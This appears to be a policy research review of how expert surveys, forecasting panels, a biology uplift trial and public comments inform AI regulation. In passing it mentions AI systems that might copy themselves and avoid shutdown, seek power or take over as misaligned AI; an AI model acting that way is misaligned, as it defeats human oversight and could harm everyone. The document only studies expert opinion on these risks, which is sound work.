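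The two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the biggest worry. Answers to the open question were spread over about 50 categories, which made it hard for any one worry to get a large share. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI and human disempowerment raises the 3% to at most about 10%. An official could still describe AI researchers as alarmed or relaxed about extinction, depending on which question is quoted.

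On policy, O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of respondents thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, a term the survey left undefined. Some safety experts, by contrast, want restrictions on open models.

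The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 American experts between August and October 2024 and compared their views with the public's. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups more often feared that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. University and business experts had similar views of the government, but 60% of the university experts lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of the business experts.

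None of these three teams reports how the broader field views outside audits, incident reporting or thresholds. The strongest evidence of support for those controls still comes from samples of people selected for their expertise in safety, governance or particular risks.

### People who don't answer

Response bias occurs when people who answer a survey have different opinions from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take Grace and colleagues' survey after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the published results would overstate concern.

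Grace and colleagues tried to prevent people's interest in the topic from affecting who responded by describing it vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and by offering $50. Pew Research Center also offered money, but after a poor initial response it rewrote its invitation to stress the topic's importance (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). That probably brought in more replies, perhaps mostly from people who already cared about the subject. Pew says its expert results represent only those who responded.

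Grace and colleagues also compared samples of people who did and didn't reply. Industry staff were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and much-cited authors replied less often than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, also reports lower citation scores among respondents. Neither imbalance seems to have affected the 2023 results much, since academics and industry staff gave the same median chance of extinction (5%) and much-cited authors answered much like everyone else. But researchers can't look up non-respondents' opinions of AI the way they can look up their employers and citations.

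In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Response bias could have inflated this figure. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing, and counting them would lower the figure only to about 49%, even if they were all sceptics like Dietterich. The views of the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey are a bigger unknown.

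If a share s of respondents hold a view, and people with that view are k times as likely as others to end up in the sample, the share in the whole field is:

s / (s + k × (1 − s))

The table applies this formula to four findings.

| Finding | As reported | If holders of the view were 1.5 times as likely to take part | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs should have outside audits (2023 survey of practices) | 98% | 97% | 96% | 94% |
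| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | 77% | 69% | 63% | 53% |
| Safety research should have higher priority (Grace and colleagues) | 70% | 61% | 54% | 44% |
| At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome (Grace and colleagues) | 58% | 48% | 41% | 31% |

Near-unanimous support for audits would survive a strong bias, but even a modest one would overturn a narrow majority. The 58% of the European panel who wanted the EU to regulate chips and computing power would fall in the same way as the figure in the last row. Officials can therefore rely more on the agreement in these surveys than on the exact split where experts disagree. But if researchers invite hardly anyone who opposes a control, k is enormous and even 98% support means little. This may have happened in the 2023 survey of practices because of how its researchers chose whom to invite, though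 many respondents worked at AI labs.

### A panel with several kinds of expert

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can test whether professions disagree because it asks them all the same forecasting questions. It began in June 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on questions about AI progress from the first three survey waves. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

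The institute found no evidence that an expert's profession explains the disagreement. Large differences between professions look unlikely, but the groups are too small to rule out moderate ones. Opinion within the panel varied widely. When asked what share of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered, a quarter of the experts said at least 50% and another quarter said 10% or less. Inviting more economists or fewer computer scientists would not have removed that disagreement.

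A panel's mix of professions may affect its answers to questions about policy and trust more than its forecasts. Pew and the OECD survey both found that people in business answered such questions differently from other experts.

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to estimate the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Such an event could be far smaller than the catastrophes in the Delphi study's top category, since a single transport accident might qualify.

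The public expects fewer disasters than experts do, even though Pew found the public much more worried about AI. In 2024, 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 15% of experts. One likely reason for the lower forecast is that LEAP's public expects AI to progress more slowly, and less capable AI can do less damage. Officials should not treat a low forecast of harm as a sign that people are content.

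The median expert in the same wave gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and the EU's new enforcement powers. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because the company had already released them. The 50% forecast doesn't show whether experts would welcome such a restriction.

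Choosing a sample of the public is as hard as choosing a sample of experts. In Pew's 2024 survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, according to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025). When LEAP asked almost the same question in April and May 2026, the figures were 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Public opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but LEAP's public group also consists largely of especially engaged people from earlier studies. Weighting them to match the population by age or education would not make them typical in other ways.

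### Safety leaders

The organisers of a 2026 summit on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their estimates were much higher than those of broader groups.

| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
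| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, by 2100 | 25% |

The LEAP question is about deaths, but people could lose control of their future without dying. One safety leader put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. However, the AI authors answered a question much like the one put to the safety leaders, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The passage of three years is also unlikely to explain it, given the LEAP figures from 2026. Most of the gap probably comes from selection, since people who think AI could end civilisation are more likely to make a career of preventing it. The organisers acknowledge this. The safety leaders could still be right, because they may also have studied the question more closely.

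Even within this narrow group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. They agreed more about priorities, with 43 of the 59 wanting more effort on the danger that people use AI to seize power, such as by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that misaligned AI takes over, but those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Some had read memos by other attendees before answering, which may have influenced their answers. An official who consulted only safety leaders would hear higher estimates of risk than from AI researchers in general, but would still have to choose between very different estimates.

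### Expertise in AI and expertise in a control

There is no register of experts on AI risk controls, so researchers often have to find them through other experts. In snowball recruitment, they ask each participant to suggest others. This helps researchers reach people who don't publish, such as company security staff, but participants tend to suggest colleagues they agree with.

Suppose a field is evenly divided over whether to license large AI models, and researchers begin their sample with ten supporters. Each person names two others, and 80% of those named share the view of the person who named them. After three rounds the sample has 150 people, and about 68% of them support licensing. The researchers could start with five supporters and five opponents instead, but only if they already knew what the main divisions were.

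Survey researchers also have to decide what kind of expertise counts. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents know AI research but are not trained forecasters and may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's future. Pew counted anyone who had presented or published at one of 21 conferences, ranging from a leading machine-learning conference to a summit on AI in finance. Someone who designs faster training algorithms is an AI expert by either standard but may have no experience with audits.

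Judging an outside audit takes several kinds of knowledge. People who test models can say whether an auditor would find a hidden fault. Someone who has regulated banks or aircraft may know better how companies treat auditors, and what happens when the company pays the auditor. Company engineers can estimate how much delay the audit would cause. Whether the audit is worth that delay is partly a question of values, on which none of these experts has special authority.

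For some controls, the most relevant experts may not work on AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a job for biosecurity specialists, and restrictions motivated by international rivalry need people who understand other governments. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Few machine-learning researchers have had to weigh catastrophic risk against global leadership professionally.

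The top-ten lists in the survey by Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts in different fields prefer different controls. An average across fields therefore depends on how many people the researchers recruited from each. Officials would learn more if researchers reported each field's results separately and asked each group only about the part of a control it knows.

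## Does disagreement shrink when experts see new evidence?

Inviting different experts can change a panel's average answer, but giving the same experts new evidence is a better test of why they disagree. If they disagree because they are uncertain about the facts, good evidence should bring their estimates closer together. It should have less effect if they are defending interests or commitments.

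Evidence can move all experts' estimates in the same direction without reducing their disagreement. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, multiplies a person's odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a danger at 20% and another at 1%, and both see a test result that is twice as likely if the danger is real. The first expert's odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%, and the second's rise from 1:99 to 2:99, about 2%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 31.

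If two experts put the probability of a danger at 20% and 1%, and both update by Bayes' rule, they will come to agree only if strong evidence keeps accumulating. After evidence 1,000 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not, their estimates would be 99.6% and 91%. A single study that fails to narrow a disagreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone is biased. Whether experts' estimates move in the direction the evidence supports is more telling.

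### A trial that surprised most forecasters

The clearest test comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the non-profit Active Site of whether AI models help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI models (5.2%).

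Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

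Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, who know this kind of work first-hand. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. All three groups overestimated how much AI would help.

The trial is strong evidence against the typical forecast. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer of the 77 succeeding would have been about one in a million. But the trial does not rule out a smaller benefit. With a true rate of 10%, four or fewer would succeed about 11% of the time. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They warn that the results may not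 apply to newer models.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates became noticeably narrower.

This looks like what the uncertainty view predicts. Most people who changed their views did so in the direction the evidence pointed. Those who didn't were not necessarily stubborn, because someone who never expected AI to help novices had little to revise, and people can cause an outbreak without AI.

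However, the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts before they answered again, so the study cannot separate the effect of the result from the influence of the group, a problem in any Delphi study. Group influence more easily explains why the nine forecasters raised their estimates. A result showing little help from AI gives no obvious reason for more worry, but a forecaster at 0.005% might reconsider on learning that the median was 0.3%.

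The most accurate forecasters should have been the least surprised by the result, yet six of the 15 lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, the same 40% as in the whole group. This is another reason for doubt, though with so few people it could be chance. Twelve of the original 77 also didn't answer again, and if they held extreme views, their absence would have narrowed the range even if nobody changed their mind.

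A better design would randomly assign forecasters to see the result, the other forecasts, both or neither. The group that saw neither would show how much estimates change over three months for unrelated reasons, such as news about AI.

The forecasters agreed most about questions close to what the trial had measured. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, their median forecast was that 7% of the novices with AI would succeed, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11% and the middle half ranged from 8% to 15%. Their estimates of outbreak risk also fell by less than their estimates of whether novices could make a virus. This is reasonable because getting from laboratory skill to a finished virus, and from there to an epidemic, depends on things the trial did not test.

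### Eight weeks of argument

Researchers can't run an experiment to test whether AI will end civilisation, so they have tried debate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants were paid to argue for months, but few changed their minds. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

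The study recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants who knew the field and expected a high risk. They read background material, argued online and held one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that debate did little to bring skeptics and people concerned about AI risk closer together. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, but much of that change may not have come from the debate. Six concerned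 participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group had. Both groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group.

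The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups also differed over whether AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected more general beliefs. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

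Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Averaged over both possible answers, learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A surprising answer could move people further.

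This is partly because a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% should therefore expect at most a 10% chance that it will be 1% or higher in 2030, because a greater chance would put the average above 0.1%.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' minds were mostly about progress in alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Skeptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Government-funded research could therefore answer one group's main question and barely affect the other group's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, another highly informative question for both groups was whether their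 own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views could be sensible, since respected colleagues may have learned something, but it could also keep each group from changing its position.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the earlier tournament may have ended in deadlock because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were. The pattern of forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects the danger to come late would make the same ones. The overestimate is harder to explain without bias, though people who mostly talk to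 worried colleagues could make the same mistake.

Argument can also make people more confident in what they already think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured opinions at a debate-style event at Harvard. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. Confidence rose across the audience, even among people whose estimates stayed the same.

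Experts who still disagree about probabilities may agree about policy. Many skeptics in the adversarial collaboration found their own estimates worrying, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups also gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasting records do not yet show officials which side to trust when experts can't persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025) covers the 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

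Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Yet people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so neither the worried nor the sceptical can claim to be the better forecasters. The comparison is imperfect because many of the questions were about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI. On the AI questions alone, the experts, who were also the more worried group, did better. But those questions were about how fast AI would improve, and the adversarial collaboration found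 that people can agree AI will become very capable and still disagree about whether it will be catastrophic.

Forecasters respond to evidence about the pace of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel the same question twice, nine months apart, and both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 the second time.

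But forecasts of how fast AI will progress can change direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows forecasters moving their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. An official who revised a rule after each change would have reversed the first revision within about a year.

### The pace of progress and its effects

Agreement about the pace of AI progress would help officials less if experts mainly disagree about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement about pace and disagreement about effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists and other groups estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast economic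 outcomes, both overall and assuming rapid progress, and gave ranges to show how uncertain they were.

The researchers combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance into four parts. If you choose a scenario at random, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's range, the result can vary because the scenarios differ, the economists disagree, or each economist is unsure.

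| Source of variance | Economic growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

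Economists' disagreement about how AI progress will affect growth contributes roughly fifty times as much variance to their growth forecasts as their disagreement about the pace of that progress. The main reason is that most economists don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much by 2030. The variance figures imply that they expect it to raise growth by about one percentage point. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If two economists at those points agreed about everything else, their growth forecasts would differ by only about 0.13 percentage points. By comparison, the middle half of overall growth forecasts ranged from 2% to 3%.

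The 0.3% figure probably understates disagreement about pace, because the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, and economists were much further apart on how likely each of those was. A quarter gave slow progress a chance below about 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Median growth was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so this gap could make two forecasts differ by about 0.26 percentage points, well short of a full point. The method counts that difference as disagreement about effects.

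Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may picture different AI systems when reading the same scenario, although the written explanations suggest that most pictured something similar. Their result contradicts an earlier analysis by Cunningham, who concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Both could be right, because the survey may have missed the people who expect the fastest progress, and those people may disagree with economists mainly about AI.

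A second survey supports the finding. In February 2026, the median economist on the LEAP panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main sample, but the two groups' economic forecasts were much the same. The groups were made up of different people, so this doesn't show that anyone kept the same forecast after changing their mind about AI.

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. If every economist had the same central forecast for each scenario and the same view of the pace, more than four-fifths of the variance would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in LEAP's early forecasts, which were mostly about AI itself, individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variance. An official who sees experts agree on a number should still ask how wide a range each of them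 would give.

These figures are about growth and jobs, and disputes about catastrophe may have different causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified the root causes of disagreement about existential risk from AI. About 40% were beliefs about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts and 11% were values. The shares depend on how the researchers sorted the arguments, but they are consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where the two sides mostly disagreed about what capable AI would do.

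### What evidence can settle before a review

If a government reviews a rule after three to five years, evidence can by then settle many disputes about what existing AI models help people do. The novices' work in the Active Site trial took eight weeks, and the full results came out six months later. But models change in the meantime, so a government would need to repeat such trials regularly.

Researchers could also ask experts beforehand how each possible result would change their risk estimates. Parry and colleagues did this for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If someone runs that trial, researchers could check whether the forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

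Disputes about whether a risk control works could often be settled in the same period, but none of these studies tested such a dispute. Researchers could hide known faults in AI models, randomly assign auditors different levels of access, and count how many faults each group finds. This experiment might take a year and would show how much access auditors need, but not whether companies would fix the faults.

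The economic effects of capable AI will take longer to measure, because companies have to adopt the systems first and changes in employment can have many causes. A review after five years might find good evidence about particular jobs, but economists could still disagree about growth in 2050.

Officials should not expect experts to agree in time about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Making the start of a law or the end of a temporary control depend on that agreement could delay either indefinitely. A review clause would work better if it referred to something measurable by the review date, such as the success rate of novices in a repeated trial. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

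## Do positions in public comments follow the commenters' interests?

If disagreement reflects interests, people's positions should match what they stand to gain or lose. Researchers can test this prediction with public comments, because the organisations that submit them often have something at stake.

In February 2025 the White House asked for views on its planned AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that helped to run the request, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. The request invited ideas that would sustain America's "AI dominance" and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", so anyone who favoured strict rules had to disagree with its premise.

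### What commenters asked for

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the responses closely and used an AI model to sort the full set. In the responses they read, technology companies broadly agreed on US leadership, more investment in energy and computing, and one national set of rules instead of separate state ones. Campaign groups wanted protection against discrimination and surveillance, and ways to seek redress. Several hundred short, hostile comments described AI training as theft of creative work, and some called for a halt to AI development. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, analysed the topics in the same docket and found a similar divide. Individuals worried about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with how to develop it.

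Many requests closely matched the commenter's line of work. Amazon, which sells secure computing to intelligence agencies, asked for more investment in classified AI infrastructure. The security company CrowdStrike warned that AI was giving unskilled attackers the abilities of a hostile state. The venture capital firm True Ventures opposed making developers liable for downstream harms. Universities have interests too, and their associations wanted more collaboration between academics and industry.

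The table sets out four disputes and what the final plan did about each.

| Issue | Lighter or voluntary approach | Stricter or compulsory approach | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits | IBM: voluntary impact assessments, not compulsory outside audits | Anthropic: compulsory tests if there is evidence of critical national security risks. Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights: enforceable bias audits | Guidance and research on evaluations, but no guardrails for high-risk uses |
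| State AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI and investors: federal rules should override them | Electronic Frontier Foundation: states are already working on fairness | Agencies may limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules |
| Open models | Meta and Cloudflare: no export limits on them | Anthropic: export limits on some model weights | Federal support for open models |
| Copyright | Some organisations: flexible "fair use" rules | Most individuals: concern about training on creative work | Not addressed |

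Companies disagreed most on issues where their businesses differed. Meta released open models and opposed limits on exporting them, while Anthropic sold closed models and wanted some limits. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said the country needed both. Carvão and colleagues also list Amazon among the companies that see openness as a danger, but the passage they quote is about using AI for cyber defence and doesn't mention open models.

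Positions on compulsory testing are harder to explain by the commenters' interests. Anthropic asked for a testing requirement that would apply to itself, whereas Google, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, said that governments should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on model development. Both companies can afford tests better than a small rival can, so that advantage does not explain why they disagree.

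Not all campaign groups wanted compulsory rules either. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, asked the national standards institute, NIST, to continue developing "voluntary" standards for managing AI risk. Several companies had made much the same request.

### What the final plan adopted

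The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. It is advice to federal agencies and has no legal force, although the president signed three binding orders alongside it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. The White House took up common requests for AI training, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business. It left out other common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses. It also gave top priority to removing ideological bias from AI, which few organisations had mentioned.

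The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes some measures that people worried about safety had wanted. It calls for research on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers) and on controlling AI systems, and it gives the government's AI testing centre a role in evaluating models. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve that centre, then called the AI Safety Institute.

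Karakanta and colleagues conclude that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns, with individuals' concerns less represented. That seems accurate, but it doesn't show that companies changed the government's mind. The administration had committed itself to American leadership and lighter regulation before it read the comments (Tech Brew, 2025). Companies knew this and wrote accordingly. OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages, and Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) quotes the company agreeing with the administration that AI creates "prosperity and freedom". The plan may therefore match the comments partly because companies asked for what they expected to get.

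Comments on formal rules can have more direct effects, because agencies must respond to significant ones. For *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used AI models to match them with the agencies' replies and final rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When an agency added a provision to a rule, it used wording from 26% of the comments matched to that provision. But an earlier study by Love, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

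### How much evidence commenters supply

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence people bring to AI dockets. They searched federal notices for AI terms, reviewed the 208 results by hand and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Together they contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments under two pages long, most of them from individuals, then dropped near-copies and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They downloaded some comments in bulk from NITRD's site, so the Action Plan docket probably supplied most of the original total. Their results are therefore not independent of the other studies of that docket.

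The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments in which they had marked the citations themselves. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. It did slightly worse on links and footnotes. The researchers sorted most sources by simple rules, such as whether a web address ended in ".gov", and used a second AI model for some of the rest. They checked 623 of that model's confident answers, and 620 were right. Sorting organisations by type was less reliable, with 84% accuracy on a test set of 100. If those errors were random, they would make the groups look more alike than they are.

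The table shows how many sources each group cited relative to businesses, adjusted for comment length and for organisations that commented more than once. A figure of 2 means the group cited twice as many sources as businesses did.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
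| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*The difference from businesses could be due to chance.

Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. Tran and colleagues write in their summary that universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources than businesses did, but only civil society groups were clearly ahead on both. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources at over three times the rate businesses did. Firms may be leaving the legal argument to their associations, so treating the two separately probably understates how much evidence industry as a whole supplies.

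The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, because food companies had done so in public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations produced 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

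Of the research papers that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. When businesses cited their own papers, 64.1% were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The figures, from Tran and colleagues, show that universities refer to their own research most often, although the researchers write in their discussion that businesses do.

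### Can industry win by supplying the information?

Tran and colleagues reason that businesses using comments for information capture would supply more technical material and cite more formal research than anyone else. Businesses supply less, so the researchers doubt that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. They add that companies have much larger advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

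The results count against a simple version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm regulators with studies. But the theory is largely about volume, and adjusting for length removes much of the volume from the comparison. In the researchers' model, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations. A business that writes twice as much as a university would therefore supply about as many sources as the university, and officials would need longer to read its comment. Businesses were also the largest group of commenters in the final set.

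The categories may also understate how much companies know. More than half of the citations were to websites, which can include technical reports that AI companies publish. A company can also describe its own test results without citing anything.

A commenter who cites many sources is not necessarily impartial. A campaign group, for example, can cite fifty studies that all support its own position. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as acting like "honest brokers", who widen policymakers' options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. But the researchers did not examine how commenters used each source, and they accept that the number and type of citations are only indirect signs of a commenter's role.

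### Who writes in

The comments in any docket come from people who heard about it and had time to respond. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three government consultations on AI and found that the groups who responded were very different.

| Consultation | Submissions | Individuals | Businesses | Universities and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 510 (447 public) | 36% | 24% | 15% |
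| US, open models, 2024 | 326 | 74% | 9% | 8% |
| Colombia, 2024 | 73 | 1% | 25% | 58% |

The Australian figures cover the public submissions, the Colombian figure for businesses covers the whole private sector, and the US and Australian figures for researchers include think tanks. Some of the variation surely comes from how each government asked for comments. Colombia gave people nine days and advertised little beyond its own website and social media. Australia allowed two months and held roundtables and an online town hall. An official might misread the raw totals as showing that Colombians see AI as an academic matter, because academics were the people who replied.

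Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. Their evidence does not support such harsh criticism of Australia, which published a response to the comments and set up a temporary expert group after submissions called for specialist oversight. They also complain that less than 1% of each population took part, but even a much larger turnout would not have made the comments representative.

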